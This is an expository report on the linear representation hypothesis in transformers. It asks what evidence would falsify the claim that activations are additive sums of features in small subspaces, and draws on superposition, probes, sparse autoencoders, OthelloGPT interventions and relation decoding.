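# What would falsify the claim that transformer embeddings are sums of features in latent subspaces

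## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models. A transformer turns each piece of a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and changes that vector step by step until it yields a prediction of the next piece. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how these networks produce their outputs, largely studies the intermediate vectors. Many researchers in the field assume that each of these vectors is a sum of vectors representing different properties of the text, and that each vector in the sum lies in a small subspace (a line, a plane or a flat set of somewhat higher dimension) specific to its property. For example, one might represent the tense of a sentence and another the day of the week it mentions.

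Whether trained networks work this way is an empirical question. To ask it precisely, we need to state the claim exactly and be clear about which "sum" we mean, because a transformer also contains a sum by design.

### From tokens to the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network looks up each token in its embedding table, which holds one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, also adds a learned vector for the token's position in the text. LLaMA, a model family from Meta, encodes position later, in the attention computation, as Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo explain in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025).

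The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two layers. For each position, the attention layer transforms the vectors at that position and earlier ones linearly, then takes a weighted average of the results, with weights it computes from the original vectors. In "We met on Tuesday", this lets information about "met" reach the position of "Tuesday". The second layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

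Neither layer replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of block k as

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

where h′ₖ is the stream after the attention layer has added its part. Unrolled, the equation makes the vector after any block equal to the input vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step which, for a fixed input, comes close to a linear map with one extra scaling factor.

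Many people call the residual-stream vector "the embedding", though the word also refers to the table at the input. Below, "embedding" and "activation" both mean the vector that a transformer holds for one token position at one layer, and "embedding table" means the fixed input vectors.

### The additive claim in symbols

The claim under test is

h(x) = b + Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ(x) + r(x)

Here x is the text up to the token in question, and h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer, a vector of d numbers. The offset b is the same for every input. Each i is a feature, a property of the input that a study claims the network represents, and fᵢ(x) is the value of that feature for x, either one number or a short list of numbers. Vᵢ is a matrix with d rows and one column for each number in fᵢ(x). Its columns span the subspace of feature i, which contains the directions in which the feature can move the activation.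 The remainder r(x) is the part of h(x) that the offset and the features don't account for.

Take d = 3 and two features, tense and weekday. Tense lies on a line: V₁ is the single column (0, 0, 1), and f₁ is 2 for the past and 0 for the present. Weekday lies in a plane: V₂ has the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and f₂ is (3, 4) for Tuesday and (−4, 3) for Friday. Let b be (1, 1, 0). For "We met on Tuesday" the formula gives

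(1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 2) + (3, 4, 0) = (4, 5, 2).

If the network's actual vector is (4.1, 5, 1.9), the remainder is (0.1, 0, −0.1), about 2 percent of the vector's length.

This example can also test the claim, which implies that changing "met" to "meet" subtracts (0, 0, 2) whether the day is Tuesday or Friday. "We meet on Friday" should therefore be near (−3, 4, 0). If it were at (−3, 4, 1) instead, neither tense nor weekday alone would account for the extra 1 on the third axis. That extra 1 would be an interaction, the part of an activation that remains after adding up the separate contributions.

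The subspace Vᵢ does not depend on x, so the subspace for tense, for example, is the same in every sentence. This requirement is most of what the claim asserts. The functions fᵢ can be arbitrarily complicated. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activation is linear. They add that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which causes considerable problems later in this report.

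### Two different sums

Under the additive claim, an activation is a sum of feature contributions, all present in one vector at one layer. The residual-stream equation also describes an activation as a sum, but its terms are the outputs of layers, which accumulate with depth. Several layers may each add part of the contribution for tense, and a single MLP output may carry dozens of features at once.

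The sum over layers holds for any transformer, trained or untrained, so no experiment could refute it. In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) rewrote each embedding in BERT, an early transformer, as a sum of four terms (input, attention, MLP and accumulated biases) and checked that the sum matches the real vector to within 10⁻⁷. They also warned that the terms are not independent, since the scaling factors in each depend on the outputs of earlier layers.

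The "small subspaces" are also partly built into the architecture. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head's output passes through a narrow matrix that restricts it to a subspace of typically 64 or 128 dimensions. Each subspace belongs to a head, and nothing in the architecture assigns it to a feature.

The sum over layers does not imply a sum over features, because the MLPs are nonlinear. A nonlinear layer's response to two features together can differ from the sum of its responses to each. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs of 0 or 1, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero gives 0 for either input alone and 1 for both, and the network adds that 1 to the residual stream. If feature contributions do add up in a trained transformer, that is therefore a result of training. Mickus and colleagues tested how close the MLPs in BERT are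 to linear by fitting the best linear map from each MLP's input to its output, over almost 900,000 embeddings. The maps left between 30 and 60 percent of the variance unexplained.

### From word offsets to subspaces

The idea is older than transformers. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied word vectors from a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model. They found that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. In the famous example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". To measure the effect, they wrote 8,000 grammatical analogy questions such as "see is to saw as return is to what?". For this one, they subtracted the vector for "see" from the vector for "saw", added the vector for "return", and chose the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result.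 With the best set of vectors, this method answered 39.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with a small fraction of a percent for guessing.

The additive formula predicts a constant offset because, when two words differ only in tense, every other term cancels in the subtraction. But a correct answer requires only that the right word be nearer than its competitors, so the score is a poor measure of how constant the offset is. The score also depended on which questions were used. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which GloVe, a later set of word vectors, reached 75 percent on one collection of analogies and fell below 30 percent on a larger one. All these vectors also come from tables with one fixed entry per word, whereas an activation deep inside a transformer depends on the whole preceding text.

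In the three-dimensional example, tense and weekday already use up all three dimensions, and a language model presumably has to track far more properties than its activations have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks use superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that are only nearly orthogonal. A space of d dimensions holds at most d exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones grows exponentially with d.

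"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrates that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. The paper's very small network had to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were nearly always active, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent sparsity, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

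Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives 0.31 although the neighbour is absent. Along the two directions further away the reading is −0.81, which the ReLU removes. If both neighbours of an absent feature are active with strength 1, the false reading is 0.62. The interference therefore stays small only while few features are active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. A network may also leave some features out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same small model, distinguishes full representation from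 partial representation, in which directions overlap and some features are still missing.

It is unclear how far this applies to real language models. Interpretability researchers often cite neurons that respond to several unrelated things as a sign of superposition, but Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

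The transformer's architecture also gives a reason to expect features to have directions. Every layer begins by taking weighted sums of the numbers in the stream, so a later neuron can pick out a feature in one step if that feature has its own direction. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) develops this argument into a theorem that any feature a transformer decodes through a linear interface, such as the final matrix that produces word scores, must occupy a linear subspace that stays the same across contexts. The theorem doesn't cover features that only an MLP's nonlinear step can extract, so testing the claim would partly mean finding out how many of those there are.

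In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) separated two claims in the linear representation hypothesis, the usual name for this family of ideas: that every feature lies along a line, and that an activation is a sparse sum of features. They disputed the first and kept the second. Their Hypothesis 1 paraphrases the older view, in which each feature has a single direction. An activation is Σᵢ vᵢ fᵢ, with many more features than dimensions, where each fᵢ is a single number that is usually zero and the vectors vᵢ are nearly orthogonal to one another. Hypothesis 2 replaces the vectors with matrices Vᵢ and the single numbers with short lists of numbers, and requires each such feature to be irreducible.

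The irreducibility condition rules out counting a group of unrelated features as one multidimensional feature. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. For example, a "location" feature may just be two one-dimensional features, latitude and longitude, which are independent. A "breed of dog" feature with one direction per breed is also reducible, because a dog has only one breed, so no two directions are active at once. The days of the week, which Engels and colleagues found arranged in a circle, can't be split in either way. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 study of how early layers pass information to later ones, also describes a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2.

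Hypothesis 2 is the additive claim without the offset b and the remainder r(x). The claim includes b because accumulated biases make up as much as 23 percent of BERT's output embedding, by the measure that Mickus and colleagues used. It includes r(x) because no real activation will match the sum exactly. The remainder needs a stated limit, because otherwise any mismatch could be assigned to it and the claim could not fail.

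### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read one feature from activations. The researcher collects texts for which the feature's value is known, records the activations at some layer, fits a matrix W and a constant c so that W h(x) + c predicts the value, and scores the predictions on new texts. Lee and colleagues list studies that recovered the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2 this way. A good score shows that the information is present in linear form, but not that the features' contributions add. In the example above, with "We meet on Friday" at (−3, 4, 1), the third coordinate is 2 for both past-tense sentences and 0 or 1 for the present-tense ones, so a probe with its threshold at 1.5 identifies the tense of every sentence correctly even though the features interact.

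A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Engels and colleagues use a version whose output is D · ReLU(E · h). Training adjusts E and D to minimize the squared error plus a penalty λ for each dictionary entry in use. The columns of D are then the Vᵢ, the outputs of the ReLU are the fᵢ, and the error is the remainder. Researchers interpret an entry by looking at the texts that activate it. The best-known entry, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. An SAE outputs a sum whatever the activations are like, so its output being a sum is no evidence for the claim.

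In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the network is running and record the effect on the output. One kind, steering, adds a feature's direction to the activation. For example, strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature makes the model more likely to write about the bridge. Another kind runs the network on two texts and replaces the part of one activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the same part of the other. Suppose "We met on Tuesday" gives the activation (4, 5, 2), and a present-tense sentence gives an activation whose third coordinate is 0. Replacing the third coordinate gives (4, 5, 0), and if that coordinate encodes tense as the researcher thinks, the network should continue as though it had read "We meet on Tuesday". According to Lee and colleagues, probes concern how a representation forms, while interventions concern whether the rest of the network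 uses it.

### How often anyone has tested it

Lee and colleagues used Google Scholar to count papers that contain the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". They found 2 new papers in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The total by December 2025 was 612, including three much older papers that use the phrase to mean something else. Lee and colleagues then sorted several dozen papers by how they use the hypothesis. Some papers appear in more than one row.

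| What the hypothesis does in the paper | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Justifies a method, such as probes, SAEs or steering | 38 |
| Serves as a premise for theory | 5 |
| Receives a theoretical argument in its favour | 4 |
| Receives supporting examples | 11 |
| Meets counterexamples | 6 |
| Undergoes an analysis of when it holds | 1 |
| Undergoes a statistical test | 2 |
| Comes in for critical discussion | 7 |

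The contrast of 38 to 2 somewhat understates the amount of testing, because supporting examples and counterexamples are also tests of a sort. Counting those, 20 papers provide evidence and 42 assume the hypothesis, with two papers in both groups. The sample is also a selection from the 612. Still, most of that evidence concerns whether a particular feature has a direction, not whether contributions add. Of the two statistical tests, one measures whether human-labelled attributes of images can be decoded from two vision networks at better than chance. Only the other tests addition, by comparing real embeddings with a version that has shuffled attributes.

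Lee and colleagues describe separately what a refutation would mean for theory and for method. A theorem that assumes the hypothesis would no longer apply to the model, layer and feature for which the hypothesis fails. If a study used the hypothesis only to justify a linear tool, its observations would still stand, but the reason for choosing that tool would be gone. Unless someone had also tried a nonlinear alternative, we wouldn't know whether it would have found more.

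## How to state the claim so that it can be false

The residual stream is a sum over layers in every transformer, so this can't count as evidence that it is a sum over features. Researchers still often cite the stream's "linearity" as a reason to trust probes, steering vectors and SAEs. In the short note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in, and finds that the answer gives these methods almost no support.

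### A sum by itself excludes nothing

Hewitt writes the outputs of all of a transformer's layers up to some depth as the columns of a matrix H. The activation at that depth is H times a vector of ones, so it is a linear combination of layer outputs with every weight equal to 1. In a network without residual connections, each layer replaces the vector instead of adding to it, so the activation is still a linear combination of layer outputs, with weight 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the others. If being such a combination is what makes a transformer linear, then every layered network is linear.

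The sum also doesn't predict what an intervention will do. If a researcher adds a vector v to the activation at one layer, later activations generally don't change by v or by a simple function of v, because every later layer receives a different input and so produces a different output. Hewitt attributes this mostly to the nonlinear step in the MLPs and to normalisation, and partly to attention, which brings in information from other positions.

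A stream that holds a single number x shows the problem. If the next layer adds ReLU(x − 1), the result is x + ReLU(x − 1). When x is −1, adding 1 to x moves the result from −1 to 0, a change of 1. When x is 0.5, adding 1 moves the result from 0.5 to 2, a change of 1.5. The result is always the stream's input plus the layer's output, but knowing this doesn't tell us how much adding 1 to x will change the result.

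Hewitt says he is not arguing against the linear representation hypothesis. He accepts that adding vectors to the residual stream often changes a model's behaviour roughly as intended, and suggests that residual connections may make functions with this property easier to learn. But that would be a fact about what training produces, which only experiments can establish. He grants that the architecture guarantees linearity only at the last layer, where the log probabilities of the predicted words depend linearly on the activation, up to a term that all words share.

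A sparse dictionary can satisfy the claim trivially in a similar way. Take any N activation vectors and build a dictionary with N entries, each of which is one of the vectors. Let fⱼ(x) be 1 for the j-th text and 0 for every other text. The dictionary then reproduces all N vectors with no offset, no remainder and only one active entry per text, which is as sparse as a decomposition can be. It satisfies the additive formula exactly, even if the vectors came from a random number generator. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, credits Leo Gao with the observation, made in a paper on SAEs with OpenAI, that a wide enough SAE could learn one entry for each data point.

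A dictionary with one entry for each combination of features fails only on new data. In the example with tense and weekday, four entries exactly reproduce the embeddings of the four sentences about meeting on Tuesday or Friday, whether or not the two features interact, but they give no prediction for "We met on Monday". A dictionary with separate entries for tense and weekday does: if "We meet on Monday" is at (p, q, 0), then "We met on Monday" should be at (p, q, 2).

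A test on new data also needs a limit on how many features can be active at once. Without one, any d independent vectors can reproduce every vector in a d-dimensional space, including new ones, because all d can be active together.

The test data must also contain combinations of features that were absent from the training data. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with a feature for colour and a feature for shape, each with three possible values. A dictionary with six entries, one for each value, would be enough, but a larger SAE might learn a separate entry for each of the nine combinations. Both dictionaries would accurately reconstruct the embeddings of new pictures of familiar combinations. If the researcher kept all green triangles out of the training data, only the dictionary with six entries could reconstruct their embeddings.

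Smith uses the example to argue against cataloguing ever more features. Researchers at Anthropic had speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features than the 34 million entries in their dictionary. They may be right, but a larger dictionary can also reduce reconstruction error by storing combinations of features it already has, so a falling error doesn't show that the dictionary contains new features.

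### All features or some features

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak form, some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions in activation space. In the strong form, all or the vast majority do. He considered the weak form well supported by 2024 and the strong form probably false.

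No counterexample can refute the weak form, because it covers only "some" features. Lee and colleagues point out that a defender can answer the circle of weekdays found by Engels and colleagues by saying that weekdays were never among the "some". Refuting the weak form would require checking every feature, and nobody has a complete list. The weak form is also too easy to confirm, since one good example makes it true and further examples add nothing. Each example does support a narrower claim about one feature in one model.

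Studies can use the same name for different features, so a feature's name is a poor guide to what a study has shown. Lee and colleagues mention one study in which "gender" means the step from "king" to "queen", and another in which it means bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". We can infer little about the second from evidence about the first. Evidence about one model also doesn't necessarily apply to its successor, which has different training data and perhaps a different architecture.

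The circle of weekdays refutes the strong form if each feature must have exactly one direction, but not if a feature can span a plane, as the additive claim allows. However, the strong form's phrase "the vast majority" comes with no number or method of counting, and "feature" is so vague that a defender can split and merge concepts until the exceptions disappear. For example, Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it isn't obvious how to decide.

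People who hold the strong form often also assume that each direction stands for something a person can recognise in the input. Smith treats this as a separate hypothesis, and I think separating the two affects what counts as a refutation.

A network might use a separate direction to store a counter, like a loop counter in a computer program, and nobody would identify it by looking at the texts that activate it. A direction without a readable meaning is therefore compatible with the additive claim, but no test that starts from labelled properties of the text can detect it.

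### One model, one layer, one feature

Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no answer until someone says for which case. Their Definition 4 requires a researcher to fix the following before the question makes sense:

- a model M and a location l inside it, usually a layer;
- a distribution D of texts;
- the set Y of values the feature can take, and a function y(x) that gives its correct value for each text x;
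- a loss L, which scores a prediction against the correct value;
- a tolerance ε, the largest average loss that still counts as success.

The definition then has two parts. The first concerns the formation of a representation. The feature is linearly represented at l in M over D if there are a matrix W and a constant c such that

E[L(W h(x) + c, y(x))] ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation at l and E stands for the average over texts from D. For tense, Y has two members. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is 1 minus the probe's accuracy, and a tolerance of 0.05 demands 95 percent.

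The second part concerns use, and it applies only if the first part holds. The researcher specifies an intervention I that changes the feature in the activation. The model uses the representation if replacing h(x) with I(h(x)) changes the output in the way that a real change in the feature would. One such intervention exchanges part of the activation for the same part of another text's activation h*:

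I(h) = Rᵀ[(1 − Π) R h + Π R h*]

R is a rotation, and Π keeps chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. In the earlier swap of "met" for "meet", R does nothing and Π keeps the third coordinate.

Naming the layer matters because theory and experiment tend to concern different layers. Several theoretical results derive linear structure from the step that turns the last activation into word probabilities, so they hold only for the last layer and don't justify a probe in a middle one. Experiments, according to Lee and colleagues, mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and nobody has yet explained why.

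The distribution matters because W must work for texts in general. If a researcher has at most d texts and their activations are linearly independent, then for any set of labels, even labels from coin tosses, some W reproduces them. As with the lookup dictionary, the probe therefore has to be tested on new texts.

These choices make a negative result informative. If L is the squared error, a standard formula gives the best possible W for a sample. Given enough data, a researcher can therefore show that no linear map meets the tolerance, not just that one probe was poorly trained.

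y(x) should also come from the text, not from the activation. Lee and colleagues allow SAE outputs as target values, but these are easy for a linear probe to predict, because the SAE computes each one by applying a ReLU to a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates.

The additive formula needs the same protection. As it stands, fᵢ(x) may depend on anything in the text, and this freedom can hide an interaction. In the earlier example, "We meet on Friday" was at (−3, 4, 1), where addition predicted (−3, 4, 0). A defender could set the tense value of that one sentence to 1, although "We meet on Tuesday" has the value 0, and the formula would fit perfectly. To prevent this, we can write

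h(x) = b + Σᵢ Vᵢ gᵢ(yᵢ(x)) + r(x)

where yᵢ(x) is a label that the researcher fixes in advance, and gᵢ turns each label into a position in the feature's subspace. Since both sentences have the label "present", gᵢ must give both the same position, and the extra 1 remains visible as an interaction.

Definition 4 applies to one feature at a time, so it can't detect such interactions. In the example, tense and weekday would both satisfy it, although their contributions don't add.

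### Which changes of coordinates matter

The numbers in an activation depend on the axes we use to measure it. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a claim about representations is incomplete until we specify which changes of axes leave it unchanged. The "group" in their title is the set of permitted changes, and the "action" is the rule for how each change affects the object in question. They consider three groups. Affine changes have the form h′ = A h + t, where A is any invertible matrix and t is any shift. Similarities permit only rotations, reflections, shifts and a uniform change of scale. Isometries permit the same changes except the change of scale.

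Probes and steering vectors show why this matters. Both are lists of d numbers, so researchers often compare them directly, or add a probe's weights to an activation as if they were a steering vector. But they respond differently to a change of axes. A steering vector v is a difference between activations, so it becomes A v. A probe w produces the reading w · h, and to keep that reading the same it must become A⁻ᵀ w, the inverse transpose of A times w. (The shift t goes into the probe's constant.)

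Let the steering vector v and the probe w both be (1, 1), and let A double the first coordinate. The steering vector becomes (2, 1) and the probe becomes (0.5, 1). The steering vector raises the probe's reading by 2 both before and after the transformation, but the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.8. Whether the probe and the steering vector "point the same way" therefore depends on how lengths and angles are defined as well as on the vectors. Yao and colleagues allow such comparisons but want that choice stated.

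For the additive claim, substitution gives

A h(x) + t = (A b + t) + Σᵢ (A Vᵢ) fᵢ(x) + A r(x)

so the sum survives every affine change, with the same feature values. The dimension of each subspace survives too, and so does the fact that two subspaces share or don't share a direction. Right angles between subspaces do not survive, and neither does the relative size of the remainder. In the first example of an additive decomposition, the remainder was about 2 percent of the vector's length. If we stretch the third axis by a factor of 10, it is about 5 percent. A researcher who claims that features are nearly orthogonal, or that the remainder is small, is therefore claiming more than that contributions add, and has to say how to measure angles and lengths.

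The claim can't always be stated in terms of angles between vectors. An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys by taking their dot products. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every query-key dot product unchanged, so the network computes the same function, but the angles between keys can change completely. Yao and colleagues conclude that such angles are not a property of the function the model computes. This operation doesn't change the residual stream, so it doesn't rule out claims about angles there.

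Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of the particular weights training produced is a fact about the model we have. They add that anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion from it must show that the same geometry appears in other training runs.

### When a failed search counts

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and discs that the opponent encloses in a line change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, known as OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to recover from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and nonlinear probes did well, so the model seemed to represent the board in a nonlinear code.

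Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained model with different labels, which marked each disc as belonging to the player to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). The percentages below are the shares of squares each method classified correctly.

| Method | First layer measured | Best later layer |
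| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 37.0 | 35.5 |
| Guessing the most likely state of each square | 61.8 | does not apply |
| Linear probe for black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear probe for mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

The difference follows from how colour depends on ownership and turn. If we write ownership as +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and turn as +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, then a disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. If the activation contains one term for ownership and another for turn, the four combinations form the corners of a parallelogram, with the black discs at two opposite corners and the white discs at the other two. No straight line separates black from white, so an additive code for ownership and turn predicts that a linear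 probe for colour will fail, even though that failure seemed to be evidence against a linear code.

Under Definition 4, the claim about black and white is false for any tolerance below 25 percent, and the claim about "mine" and "yours" is true in the later layers at a tolerance of 1 percent. Li and colleagues were right about the feature they tested, but it wasn't the only way to describe the board.

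Changing the labels after a failure looks suspiciously like the escape open to defenders of the weak form. In the extreme case, a researcher could pick any vector w and define the feature as w · h(x), which makes it linear by definition. Nanda and colleagues discuss a less obvious case, in which a hypothetical model that computes gravitational forces has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, but Newton's law contains the squared distance, so we could equally call it a linear representation of the quantity the model needs.

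The new labels for Othello are more than an excuse because they led to a further prediction that could have failed. If the model uses the "mine" direction for a square to choose moves, adding that direction to the residual stream should make it choose moves as though that disc had changed sides. Nanda and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions by adding the direction at every layer. They counted errors against the altered board, where an error is either an illegal move among the model's top predictions or a legal move missing from them. The intervention reduced errors from 2.72 per position to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more elaborate method, which adjusts activations step by step using a nonlinear probe, left 0.12. To erase a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the "empty" direction, which reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

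Smaller versions of the model show why formation and use need separate tests. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes recover the board from a one-layer model about as well as from the first layer of larger ones. But interventions show that the one-layer model doesn't use this information to predict the next move, so it meets the first part of Definition 4 and fails the second. A model with four layers and one attention head per layer does use the information.

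Facts about the world present a harder case, because nobody has found a change of labels that rescues them. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one matrix and one constant could take a model from a subject to the answer for a given relation, for example from Miles Davis to the trumpet. They read the subject's activation s at the last token of the name, in a middle layer. The target was the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the next word. Their approximation was

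βW s + b

W is the average of eight matrices, one for each example of the relation, that measure how small changes in s affect the target. The factor β corrects for W's underestimate of the size of the change. The map counts as faithful for a subject if its top word is the same as the model's.

Hernandez and colleagues found linear maps that were faithful for most subjects in 48 percent of the 47 relations they tested. The relation from company to CEO was among the failures. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods they tried agreed with it more than 6 percent of the time at any layer. The worst results were mostly for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. They suggested that such sets of answers may be too large for a linear code at a single layer, and that the model may use a more complicated procedure spread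 over several layers.

Merullo and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They found that linear maps for a relation tend to form when its subjects and objects often occur together in the training data. Lee and colleagues give country and capital as an example of a frequent pair, and company and CEO as an infrequent one. The finding is a correlation, but it makes the failures less arbitrary, since a map that fails for obscure companies might succeed for famous ones.

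The result for the CEO relation doesn't yet refute the claim that a company's activation contains a linear contribution for its CEO. Maps estimated from eight examples don't carry over to other companies, but a map that does could still exist. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so some matrix will almost certainly fit all 69 companies perfectly, and that fit wouldn't be evidence for the claim. With so few known facts, a researcher can neither reliably find the best map nor rule one out.

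It is also unclear whether the activation contains the information. In OthelloGPT, nonlinear probes showed that the activation contained the board, so the linear probes had missed information that was there. Hernandez and colleagues compared only linear methods. Perhaps the activation for a company doesn't contain its CEO at all, and the model works out the name later, when it is needed. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, makes the related point that a chess system may move its knights correctly without explicitly representing the rule anywhere. Information missing from an activation can't be a counterexample to a claim about how the activation is built, though its absence does limit how much of the model's knowledge the claim covers.

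A linear map's success can also mislead. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the measurements on OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model. The map for a country's capital agreed with the model 87.5 percent of the time, and the map for a person's father agreed 7.5 percent of the time. They then estimated, without using any examples of the relation, what the model was likely to output about each subject after the neutral phrase "is known for". Across 28 relations, the maps tended to agree with the model more often when this estimate ranked the model's own answer, right or wrong, more highly (rank correlation 0.74). On this account, a linear map works mainly when the subject's activation already carries the answer the model will give.

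The exceptions depended on how many answers were possible. Maps from names to genders, which have only two possible answers, did better than the estimate predicted. Maps to fathers, mothers and CEOs, which have hundreds of possible answers and hardly any that two subjects share, did worse. The map from people to universities looked good partly because the test scores only the first token, and for 54 of 91 people the model's answer began with "University". A tolerance therefore means little without the score a simple guess would get. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and the scaling factor on the same subjects they scored, so their faithfulness figures are probably somewhat too high.

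A linear probe can fail even when the activation is an exact sum of features. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and at most one is active at a time, with strength 1. The possible activations are these three points and (0, 0). The third feature's point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so no straight line separates it from them, and only a nonlinear probe can detect that feature.

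Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, bound the number of dimensions that linear probes need to read every feature. If at most k of m possible features are active at once, the probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions, and on the order of k² log m is enough. Nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k), by the classical theory of compressed sensing. When the number of dimensions is between the nonlinear and linear requirements, an activation can be a sum of features that a nonlinear method can recover but a linear probe can't.

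A failed probe is evidence against a linear readout once the researcher has shown that the information is present and has enough examples to find the best linear map. It is evidence against the additive claim only if something else also rules out a sum whose features are hard to read out. The researcher should fix the labels and the tolerance before anyone sees the result, which is the purpose of pre-registration.

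### Five commitments

The additive claim makes five commitments that researchers can test separately:

1. **Contributions add:** changing one feature moves the activation by the same vector, whatever values the other features have.
2. **They occupy separate small subspaces:** each feature has a few dimensions of its own, which don't grow with the number of combinations.
3. **Each has a fixed shape within its subspace:** a feature's values keep the same arrangement, such as a line or a circle, in every context.
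4. **Together they cover the activation:** on new texts, the remainder stays below a limit set in advance.
5. **The model uses them:** changing one contribution changes the output as a real change in that feature would.

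## Testing whether two features' contributions add

The first commitment, that contributions add, has a simple test. Take two features with two values each, such as whether a statement contains the word "not" and whether it begins with the name "Alice". This gives four kinds of text, or cells. Let h(1,0) be the average activation over texts with "not" but without "Alice", h(0,1) the average over texts with "Alice" but without "not", and so on. If the contributions add, inserting "not" moves the average by the same vector with or without "Alice":

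h(1,1) − h(0,1) = h(1,0) − h(0,0)

Moving everything to one side gives

h(1,1) − h(1,0) − h(0,1) + h(0,0) = 0

If the left side isn't zero, its value is the interaction. Suppose h(0,0) = (1, 1), h(1,0) = (3, 1) and h(0,1) = (1, 2). Then "not" adds (2, 0) and "Alice" adds (0, 1), so if the contributions add, the average for texts with both should be (3, 2). If the observed average is (3, 4), the interaction is (0, 2), twice the contribution of "Alice".

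The offset b cancels in this calculation, as do any other additive features that are equally common in all four cells. The easiest way to keep them equally common is to write every sentence in all four versions. Affine changes of axes preserve the sum, so they can't create or remove an interaction. Two features with p and q values allow (p − 1)(q − 1) independent tests of this kind, so two tenses and seven weekdays give six.

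Noise keeps the measured interaction from being exactly zero. If a coordinate varies within each cell with standard deviation σ, and each cell has n independent texts, the measured interaction in that coordinate has a standard error of 2σ/√n. With σ = 1 and n = 100 this is 0.2, so an interaction of 2 would be ten standard errors from zero. But an activation may have 4,096 coordinates, and their errors together make a vector of length about 12.8 even if there is no interaction. To avoid mistaking this length for an interaction, a researcher can measure the interaction twice, on separate halves of the texts, and take the dot product of the two results. On average this equals the squared length of the true interaction, which is zero if there is none.

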